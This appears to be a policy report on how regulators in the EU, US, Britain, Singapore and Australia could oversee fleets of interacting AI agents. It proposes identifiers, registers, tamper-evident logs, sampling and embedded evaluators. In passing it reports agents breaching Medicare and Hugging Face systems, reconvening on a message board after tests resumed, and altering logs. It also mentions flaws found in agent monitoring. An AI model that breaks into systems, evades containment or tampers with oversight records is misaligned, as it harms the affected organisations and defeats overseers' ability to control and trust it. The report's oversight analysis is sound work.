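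Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, describe the Code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. It asks developers of models with systemic risk to:

- consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems or fails to coordinate with them;
- take account of its ability to use tools and interact with other AI systems;
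- test it with the tools and surrounding software that it would have as an agent;
- put safeguards in place, which can include techniques for making groups of agents safer.

The Code's examples of such techniques include ways of identifying agents, communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Developers do not have to adopt any of these. They choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify their choice to the AI Office.

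Nugteren stresses that testing one model's tendencies also cannot reveal emergent outcomes. In a 2024 experiment, researchers combined Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The experiment concerned people who deliberately misuse a pair of models, so it does not measure how often ordinary agents would cause harm by accident.

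The European Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary at this stage". It has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### Are the existing duties enough?

A Commission spokesman has called the EU's rules "fully fit for purpose". The best argument for this view is that the AI Act already requires companies to consider how their systems interact with others, though its drafters were not thinking of fleets. Providers of high-risk systems must manage reasonably foreseeable risks (Article 9), make their systems as resilient as possible to errors caused by contact with other systems (Article 15), and analyse interactions after release (Article 72). As agents from different companies deal with one another more often, a provider will find it harder to claim that a harmful interaction was unforeseeable.

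The rules on models also apply far beyond high-risk uses. So few developers supply the models that a regulator that supervises those developers well can influence nearly every fleet. Other laws fill some of the remaining gaps. For example, a competition authority is better placed than the AI Office to deal with pricing agents that collude. Better guidelines could also arrive sooner than a new law, since the Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

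Gardhouse and colleagues are less confident. They argue that the Act assumes a company can assess most of a product's risks before selling it, but an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later. They also find that operators' duties are weak. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee and stop it, but an operator does not clearly have to implement complex oversight measures.

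Their other main concern is that nobody knows everything an agent does. The model's developer, the system's provider and the operator each know part of it, and there is more to know when the agent interacts with other companies' agents. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting by pooling the information that companies already supply under the Act, for instance at the AI Office.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers. It had about 125 staff in late 2025, and The New Indian Express gives the same figure for October 2026. They are spread across six units, only two of which would enforce the rules on agents. METR, which focuses on a narrower set of risks, has about 30 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

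The Commission's argument works reasonably well for a fleet like OpenAI's in July, where the developer was also the operator, so a regulator would know whom to question and fine. It is much less convincing for agents from several companies, because each company's duties cover only its own product.

### An example: three agents and a power cut

Suppose it is 2028 and the rules for sensitive uses are in force. Three companies in one EU country run agents that affect the electricity supply. Each agent comes from a different provider, and each provider has met its obligations.

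- A grid operator's agent disconnects parts of the network to prevent dangerous overloads.
- A charging company's agent charges 100,000 electric cars when electricity is cheap.
- An energy trader's agent decides when to sell power stored in large batteries.

One evening the electricity price falls. As instructed, the charging agent starts charging all the cars, and the trading agent holds back its stored power because it predicts that the price will soon recover. Demand exceeds what the local network can safely carry, so the grid agent follows its own instructions and disconnects a district, and a patient who depends on medical equipment at home dies.

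The grid agent is probably high-risk, because the Act covers safety components used in supplying electricity. The other two probably are not, since they buy, use and sell power but do not protect the network.

| Company | Must it report under the AI Act? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the grid agent | Yes, if a link between its agent and the death is at least reasonably likely | National market surveillance authority |
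| Grid operator | Yes, once it identifies a serious incident | The provider first, then the national authority |
| Providers and operators of the charging and trading agents | No, because their agents are not high-risk | – |
| Developers of the underlying models | Only if the model has systemic risk and they can link the incident to it | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The provider would have at most ten days to report the death. Without a death or other serious harm, it might have nothing to report, because a power cut of a few hours is arguably not an "irreversible" disruption. An equivalent reporting duty under another EU law could also limit what the provider has to report under Article 73.

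The provider's report would describe a safety agent that disconnected an overloaded district, as it was designed to. It might not explain why demand had jumped or why the batteries had not been used, because the other two companies would hold those records.

The national authority could demand the grid agent's documentation and data and, under certain conditions, its source code. It could also order changes or take the agent off the market. Article 82 lets an authority demand action on a high-risk system that still presents a risk even though it complies with the rules. But withdrawing the grid agent would remove the only one of the three agents that was protecting the network.

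The authority would have a weaker basis for acting against the charging and trading agents. It could check whether their providers had classified them correctly and order corrections if it found a breach. If it found no breach, it could not use Article 82, which covers only high-risk systems. It would probably have to rely on general product safety law and show that one of these agents presented a serious risk by itself.

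The AI Office could question the models' developers, but in this case no model was faulty. Neither authority has a clear power under the Act to order the three companies to change how their agents respond to one another. An energy regulator might have that power under energy-sector rules. Claims for compensation would fall under EU product liability law and national law.

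## What regulators in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore can do

None of these four countries has a general AI law like the EU's. They regulate agents mainly through laws on consumer protection, competition, personal data and particular industries, most of which were written before companies ran fleets of agents. Public bodies in all four have also published voluntary guidance or research on agents, but the documents that discuss groups of agents are not legally binding.

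### The United States

#### Standards at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US federal body that works most directly on agents. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies.

In February 2026 CAISI launched a programme to make agents secure and able to work with one another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the programme into voluntary guidelines for standards that industry will write, support for open protocols through which agents communicate, and research into how agents prove their identity to people and to other agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the research led to ten design principles in October. CAISI has no power to inspect a fleet, demand an operator's records, impose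 a fine or make anyone adopt the programme's results.

Also in October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break the rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the NIST centre involved CAISSI. This is apparently a new name for CAISI, since a recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

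The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. Confirming containment might have helped OpenAI, whose agents set up a new message board the day after the company resumed its tests in July. But the practices apply to developers' own training and tests, not to a retailer's refund agents or a market in which many companies' agents trade.

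Voluntary standards can gain force if others adopt them. A large customer can write one into its contracts, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can enforce the law against most kinds of business, whatever technology they use. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

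Section 5 applies to operators as well as developers. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition carelessly and that staff had wrongly accused customers of shoplifting as a result. Outside vendors had supplied the technology, but the FTC acted against Rite Aid, which accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The same reasoning could apply to a retailer whose AI agents wrongly denied refunds to thousands of customers, even if each agent had passed its tests individually.

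The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken the resulting order.

Section 6(b) of the same Act may be more useful for learning about groups of agents. It lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It could also question all the operators of agents in one market and compare their answers, which no single operator could do. However, a study would describe only how the agents had behaved so far and would not monitor them continuously.

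The FTC could still act on its findings only against a particular company that had broken the law. Collusion without an agreement is especially hard to challenge. In 1984 a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order against makers of petrol additives, whose pricing practices had allegedly helped keep prices high without an agreement between them. The court required evidence that the companies had intended to restrict competition or had no legitimate business reason for the practices. Two companies whose pricing agents had learned to match each other's prices could offer much the same defence.

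The FTC also cannot use Section 5 against banks or airlines, which other federal agencies regulate. Its current investigation of AI companies concerns possible harm to consumers, not how agents should interact.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court as a law or contract.

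A company's public promise might have some indirect legal effect, because the FTC has long treated breaking such a promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as a form of deception. The FTC would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead consumers and that it mattered to them. A promise to appoint an auditor is easy to check and much more specific than a promise of good internal controls.

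The accord's larger limitation is that it covers only its six signatories, which build models or the chips that run them. Their controls could improve the models inside many fleets, but the other companies that operate agents have made no commitments under it.

#### State laws

States have gone further than Congress, but they too have concentrated on the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

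A retailer with 100 refund agents has no duties under New York's RAISE Act, and neither does a software firm that builds agents on someone else's model. The state may learn that a developer's model has failed dangerously, but it will not learn under the Act how many fleets run on that model.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but annual audits are less suited to a fleet of AI agents, whose tools and permissions may change many times between audits.

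California has a law similar to New York's, SB 53, which since January 2026 has required developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face exposed data but injured nobody, so that provision might not cover it. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls.

Two more California bills rely on private auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Because the bill covered applications, a certifier could in principle examine a finished agent as well as the model inside it. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow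 rules of conduct. It would improve the supply of trustworthy auditors without requiring operators to hire one.

| State measure | Who has duties | Does it reach agents in use? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Only through the developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers subject to annual audits from 2028 | Only through the developer |
| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | Private certifiers and developers that seek certification | Possibly, if a developer has an application certified |
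| California, AB 1405 (2025 version) | AI auditors | Only if someone commissions an audit |

State AI laws may not all survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### Britain

British regulators apply existing rules to AI within their own fields. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has no enforcement powers of its own.

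The four regulators set out their thinking in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026. They describe it as a contribution to debate, not policy. Their main example is a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, books deliveries and issues refunds, and works with other agents that adjust prices and order stock. This deployment could concern all four.

| Regulator | Possible concern | Main powers |
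|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | The assistant misuses personal data or makes important decisions about customers without proper safeguards | Investigate, order changes, and fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | It recommends store credit or insurance | Decide which firms may offer financial services, restrict them and fine them |
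| Ofcom, the communications regulator | It searches several websites, which could make it a regulated search service | Require the provider to reduce the risk of illegal or harmful content, and fine it |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | It wrongly refuses refunds, relies on unfair terms or helps competitors collude | Investigate and fine, without going to court first |

The CMA's fines for breaches of consumer law can reach 10% of a company's global turnover, as Lewis Silkin, a law firm, points out.

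#### The "many hands" problem

Accountability for an agent is divided among the companies behind it, which Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls the "many hands problem". Each company can do something the others cannot. The model's developer can build in logging and an emergency shutdown, the product's builder can adapt those controls to a particular use, and the operator can watch what the agent does.

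The regulators say that companies remain responsible for complying with the law, however independently their AI agents act. If a retailer's agent unlawfully refuses a refund, the retailer cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software.

Responsibility is harder to establish when agents from several companies interact. The DRCF acknowledges that errors can pass from one agent to another until their source is difficult to find. If agents combine data without human involvement, it may also be unclear which company is legally in charge of that data. Customers may not know where to complain. Each company may still be responsible for its own legal duties, but someone has to find out which one failed to meet them.

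Companies and other respondents asked the regulators to clarify how responsibility is divided. Some in industry argued that monitoring every step of a group's decisions was impractical and that regulators should focus on results. That would be reasonable for one retailer's refunds, where a wrong result is easy to recognise and one company is responsible for it. But when a failure involves several companies, the result alone would not identify the cause.

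#### Harm from groups of agents

The paper recognises the risk of emergent outcomes, and much of its evidence concerns collusion. In simulated markets, agents running on language models have kept prices above the competitive level or divided a market between them without being told to. The DRCF cautions that all these results come from controlled experiments.

The CMA has perhaps the most useful power for such cases, the market investigation. This lets it examine a whole market and order changes if some feature of that market harms competition, without having to prove that any company broke the law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that the CMA is considering whether its existing tools, including market investigations, could apply to interacting agents.

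If the German petrol stations described earlier had been in Britain, the CMA could have investigated them all together and, if it found harm to competition, restricted how their software set prices. This is much closer to a power over an open agent population than anything in the AI Act. But a market investigation can take 18 months or more, and it deals only with competition, so it would not help if interacting agents caused a power cut or spread a security flaw.

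The regulators also use agents. The CMA has built some that go through online purchases to detect "drip pricing", where a seller adds unavoidable charges late in the process. The DRCF suggests that "transparency agents" might one day monitor dealings between other agents and keep an audit trail, but it does not propose requiring companies to let them in.

Lewis Silkin criticises the paper for describing new and serious risks while offering little beyond more research and discussion. It also sees a tension between describing such risks and claiming that existing rules are adequate. This second criticism seems fair for harm that no single company causes, but less fair for a badly run fleet, because the regulators can already investigate and punish its operator.

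The ICO has to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* predicts will cover agents directly and carry weight in enforcement. Since February 2026, however, the law has given companies more freedom to make significant decisions about people without human involvement, provided that they have safeguards.

#### The call for a single regulator

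On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single regulator able to enforce it, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee concluded that current law places most of the burden on companies that deploy AI and too little on those that develop it.

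It also found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose an unacceptable risk. The government's AI Security Institute does test models, but it has no statutory powers and relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Britain therefore has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to evaluate a model without the developer's consent.

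Under the committee's proposal, every company in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, in proportion to its role and the seriousness of the risk. The new body would monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The proposal would address the many hands problem more directly than current law, because developers would have duties of their own. But the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. A regulator designed to address those concerns would still need specific powers to examine how different companies' agents affect one another.

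The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

### Singapore

Singapore has written the most practical official guidance for companies that want to run agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework has four dimensions:

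- Assess and limit risks in advance. A company should choose suitable tasks and restrict each agent's independence and its access to tools and data.
- Make people meaningfully accountable. The company should decide who is responsible for what, and which actions need human approval.
- Use technical controls throughout an agent's life, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Enable users to act responsibly, by telling them what an agent can do and training them where necessary.

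For the refund fleet, this might mean capping each payment, requiring a manager's approval above the cap and training staff to recognise mistakes. The framework also advises companies to test agents both individually and together.

The framework is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it, although it remains legally responsible for what its agents do. The framework also gives IMDA no power to demand records or stop a fleet.

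Other Singaporean bodies can enforce parts of the same advice. The data protection commission can fine larger companies up to 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore for misusing personal data. The competition commission can act against companies that fix prices. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that include agents. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how the authority judges a bank's risk management, so banks would have a stronger reason to follow them than online retailers have for following IMDA's framework.

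The framework best suits a single company operating all the agents, which can set their permissions and test them together. It is less useful for an open population of agents, where no company can do either for the whole group.

### Australia

Australia's main official study of interacting agents is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published on 10 August. The department presents it as an analytical framework for companies, researchers and policymakers. The report creates no duties, and the department has not announced that it will turn the framework into law.

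The study sorts groups of agents by how much control their operators share, from one company's fleet to open environments, and examines who could act on each risk. It also identifies risks that nobody can currently control, which could help the government decide where it needs new powers.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares interactions between agents from different organisations to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight is routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems work under a shared framework. Australia and Singapore have no comparable arrangement for agents. If an Australian company's purchasing agent dealt with a Singaporean supplier's sales agent, each country could apply its own laws to the company within its jurisdiction, but neither would automatically obtain both companies' records.

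Australia, like Britain, depends on existing regulators for enforcement. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on current laws and did not adopt the mandatory AI rules the government had earlier considered. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has already applied consumer law to an automated system. It took the hotel comparison site Trivago to court over an algorithm that displayed some hotels more prominently partly because they paid Trivago more, although the site's advertising suggested it helped people find the cheapest rates. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

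The Trivago case involved one company and one algorithm, and the court could compare Trivago's claims with its results. If a group of agents came from many companies, the ACCC would have no single set of claims to test.

### Sector regulators or a single overseer

All four countries rely heavily on regulators that each cover a particular subject or industry, with good reason. The FCA knows how an unsuitable loan harms a borrower, and the CMA knows how companies avoid competing. An agent often causes a familiar kind of harm in a new way, and these regulators can act on it without first deciding what counts as an agent. They also have staff, legal powers and court decisions to build on. Mondaq reports that the ICO told the parliamentary committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

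A single AI regulator would not remove the need for coordination either. An agent that sells insurance would still have to comply with financial, privacy and consumer law. Digital Watch warns that countries with one lead authority may develop gaps where these fields meet.

The argument against sector regulators is that each sees only part of what happens. Ashurst, another law firm, gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service. All four members of the British forum might have an interest in the case. They would have to decide who acts first, and they might expect different things of the same company.

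A worse problem arises if none of them has a reason to act. Suppose the power cut in the earlier example happened in Britain. Ofgem, the energy regulator, does not belong to the DRCF. It could question the grid operator, but decisions by a charging company and a battery trader would also have contributed to the power cut. The ICO would have no case if the agents had not misused personal data, and the CMA would have none if competition had worked normally. Each regulator could correctly find no breach in its own field without anyone explaining how the three agents together caused the failure.

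Correlated failures pose a similar problem. Suppose a flaw in one model affects agents at five banks, five telephone companies and five energy suppliers. Each industry's regulator would see five failures and might treat them as a problem confined to that industry. Only someone who combined the three sets of reports would notice that 15 failures had a common cause. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) gives its members a place to share information, but it cannot require companies to send it reports, and it does not include every regulator whose industry uses agents.

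Sector regulators are therefore well placed to deal with harm they can trace to one operator. But none of these countries has a body with both a duty to look for patterns of harm across sectors and the power to obtain the records that would reveal them.

| Body | Power | Reach over fleets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Research and voluntary standards | Indirect, if developers and operators adopt its standards | Cannot inspect or enforce |
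| FTC, United States | Can demand information and act against unfair or deceptive practices and unfair competition | Strong over one operator, except in exempt industries such as banking | Needs a particular company that broke the law |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and penalties | Through large developers of frontier models | Does not cover most operators |
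| CMA, Britain | Fines, and market investigations that can lead to binding changes | One fleet, or a whole market if competition suffers | Slow, and limited to competition and consumer harm |
| ICO, FCA and Ofcom, Britain | Investigations, orders and fines | Operators within each regulator's field | No shared duty to look for patterns across fields |
| IMDA, Singapore | Voluntary framework for agents | Useful to an operator that chooses to follow it | Cannot enforce the framework |
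| Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia | Research and policy advice | None directly | The 2026 study has no legal force |
| ACCC, Australia | Court action under competition and consumer law | Operators that break those laws | Weak where no single company is at fault |

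## Making agent fleets visible to a regulator

Nobody routinely collects the records a regulator would need to notice a problem that spans several companies. Visibility means that a regulator can learn which agents are running, whom they are running for, what they do and how they interact. No single record provides all of this, so a regulator would need several tools.

| Question | Instrument | What a regulator might learn about the refund fleet |
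|---|---|---|
| Which agents are running? | Agent identifiers | Agent 57 made a particular payment |
| For whom? | Register of operators | Agent 57 belongs to the retailer, whose emergency contact is on file |
| With what permissions? | Certificates attached to the identifier | It may refund up to $200 without approval |
| In contact with whom? | Activity logs | It acted on a message from a courier company's agent |
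| With what effect? | Aggregate reports and incident notices | Refunds tripled overnight, at this retailer and six others |

Evaluators who work inside a company can check whether such records are complete and accurate.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a checkable label that ties an agent to its operator and, where needed, to its model and permissions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into three parts. Identity binding links the agent to a verified person or company. Certification adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The identifier is a unique number that can point to both the verified identity and the certified claims.

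The number belongs to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. The retailer's 100 refund agents would therefore have 100 numbers, even if they all ran on the same model. The system could work as follows:

1. When the retailer starts an agent, an issuer verifies the retailer's identity and gives the agent a number and a cryptographic key.
2. The agent uses the key to sign its messages to other parties, such as a bank.
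3. The bank checks the signature and stores the number with its record of the payment.
4. If something goes wrong, an authority takes the number from the bank's record and asks the issuer who is behind it.

The bank does not need to know the operator's name. Chan and colleagues compare the issuer to an internet provider, which can identify a customer for a criminal investigation without publishing the customer's details. A law would have to set out when an authority could ask the issuer for the name.

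Existing identifiers only partly trace an agent's activity. A login token can identify a user to one service, but it cannot connect the same agent's activity across several services. An IP address may change, or many users may share it. A good identifier would also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so an investigator could reassemble a harmful job the agent had split into smaller tasks.

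Identifiers fail if someone steals the key, or if an operator gives one key to its whole fleet. Certificates can also be worthless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

#### NIST's work on agent identity

*AI Identity* (2026) explains that standards groups mostly treat an agent as a running program rather than as a user. An agent may act differently each time it gets the same instruction, so its behaviour cannot identify it. Instead, the program carries a signed document with its name and the domain it belongs to. One proposal, AIMS, adds the owner's name so that an investigator can trace an action to a person or organisation.

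*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Its first results would help an operator manage its own fleet but do little for open settings where agents come from many operators.

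In their paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last longer than one task, and how to make logs tamper-proof. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Ten design principles followed in October, but on its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST centre responsible (NCCoE) still describes the project as a potential one and asks for feedback. The centre plans to produce a practical guide, which companies would not have to follow.

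### Registers of operators

An agent's identifier is of little use unless someone has recorded who operates the agent. Under a registration rule, a company whose agents exceeded a certain number or level of risk would give the authority its legal name, an emergency contact, the models it uses and the kinds of action its agents may take. The authority could consult this register at any time.

Registering operators would make more sense than registering agents, since an operator can start or stop hundreds of agents within minutes. A regulator would have learned less from Moltbook's inflated count of agents than from a verified list of their owners.

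Registers go out of date, and companies may split their fleets to stay below the threshold. Companies with something to hide may not register at all. Financial regulators reduced non-registration with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies that trade. Since 2018, European rules have barred investment firms from trading for a client that needs a code but lacks one. A similar rule could require banks and online marketplaces to refuse agents whose operators have not registered.

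### Activity logs

A log records what each agent did, and it is usually written by the operator's software and stored by the operator. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that regulators should require a log entry every time one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Without such entries, she argues, someone harmed by the combined actions of three companies' agents would find it nearly impossible to show which agent was responsible.

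Software engineers have published common formats for these records, but the law rarely requires companies to keep them. In the EU, once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers and operators will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and authorities will be able to request them. A fleet of agents that handles refunds would normally fall outside those rules.

Operators can delete logs, and agents may be able to change them, as some did during the July attack. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring and logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. Later that month, it reported that two researchers who spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents had found several new vulnerabilities.

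Operators can make tampering easier to detect by adding to each log entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it. They then regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, which never has to see the log's contents. If anyone later changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But this does not reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded. It helps if both operators record each handoff between their agents, because an investigator can then compare the two versions.

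### Why random samples miss interactions

Suppose a regulator obtains 70,000 messages between agents, about as many as METR counted in the July attack, and its staff have time to read a random 1%, or 700.

If 70 of the messages each reveal the problem by themselves, perhaps by describing a plan to break into another company, the chance of reading at least one is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.505, or about half.

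But the problem may be apparent only to someone who reads two particular messages together. For example, one agent might receive an instruction to copy files from a server. Another message, sent hours earlier to a different agent, might mention that the server belongs to a customer. Neither message is alarming alone. The chance that the sample includes both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For an even chance of reading both, the staff would need to read about 71% of the messages, or nearly 50,000.

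Now suppose each message carries a task number, and the 70,000 messages belong to 7,000 tasks of ten messages each. The staff could choose 70 complete tasks at random and still read only 700 messages.

| What reveals the problem | 700 random messages | 70 random tasks of ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| One particular pair of messages in the same task | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any one of 70 such pairs, each in a different task | About 0.7% | About 50% |

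With linked records, the staff are 100 times as likely to find a particular pair of messages for the same amount of reading, assuming both belong to one task. If they don't, an investigator needs another link, such as the server's address, and must be able to search all the messages for it.

AI models could read every message, but they would have the same difficulty finding connections between messages. There are about 2.4 billion possible pairs among 70,000 messages, and only 315,000 of them are pairs from the same task. AI reviewers also make mistakes, as METR found when it used them to study the July attack.

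Random sampling is still a good way to estimate how often a common fault, such as a wrong refund, occurs. But to find harmful interactions, a regulator needs operators to keep complete records and link them when the agents act, because investigators may not be able to reconstruct the links later.

### Aggregate reports

Operators could also regularly send a regulator totals, such as the number of agents running on each model, the actions they took and the failures staff found. The regulator could then compare companies without reading individual messages.

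*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version for finance. Each firm would monitor its own models, and the regulator would use software to analyse anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would provide a further check.

Even simple totals can show whether agents tend to fail together. Suppose the retailer reports its refund agents' failures each day for a year. The average is one a day among 100 agents, and the variance is 10.8. If the agents failed independently, the variance would be about 0.99. Rearranging the formula given in the first section, the regulator can estimate the correlation between any two agents' failures:

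ρ = (10.8 / 0.99 − 1) / 99 ≈ 0.1.

If operators also report which model version their agents use, the regulator can check whether agents using the same version at different companies fail on the same days, which would suggest a shared flaw.

However, a short record may miss a rare shared flaw, and operators may define "failure" differently. Totals also cannot show which agents interacted, so a regulator that found a suspicious pattern would still need the logs.

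### Incident notices and the Medicare breach

An incident notice is a company's report to the authority that something has gone wrong. Because the authority learns of the incident from the notice, the system takes few resources to run, but it depends on the company discovering the incident and reporting it promptly.

OpenAI took a long time to discover and report its agents' breach of an Australian government website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agents gained access on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hack among the incidents that companies admitted after the attack on Hugging Face.

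OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 31 August and been subject to a 72-hour limit, like the one New York will apply to large developers from 2027, it would have had to report it by 3 September.

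The first delay would have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored its agents more effectively or the government had noticed the intrusion itself. An identifier might have helped the government trace the agents, but only if the agents had used it while breaking in.

Data-breach laws such as Australia's usually require the organisation that holds the data to give notice. They do not fit well when the company whose agents broke in learns of the breach first. A notification rule for agents would need to bind the operator of the intruding agent as well as the organisation it enters. The EU's Article 73 duty would not cover every such case, because it applies to providers of high-risk systems.

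### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can read internal records, question staff and write a report. The company keeps the records, and the public sees only what the evaluator is free to publish. Regulators have no automatic right to the evidence, although some could demand it with a subpoena.

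The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Two people interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve complete reports.

Anthropic then gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, examines the terms in detail.

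| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests and attempts to defeat safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
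| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Covers one run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

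Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in METR's case. It cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR has since published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. But METR had reviewed earlier reports without this access, so the new reviews do not show how much difference the access makes.

Faculty is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Faculty's owner, Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

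OpenAI has not yet kept its pledge. Its evaluators can see some of the material its own researchers use, including unreleased models and training data. But thezvi notes that they cannot read the company's internal chat and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so later ones could go further.

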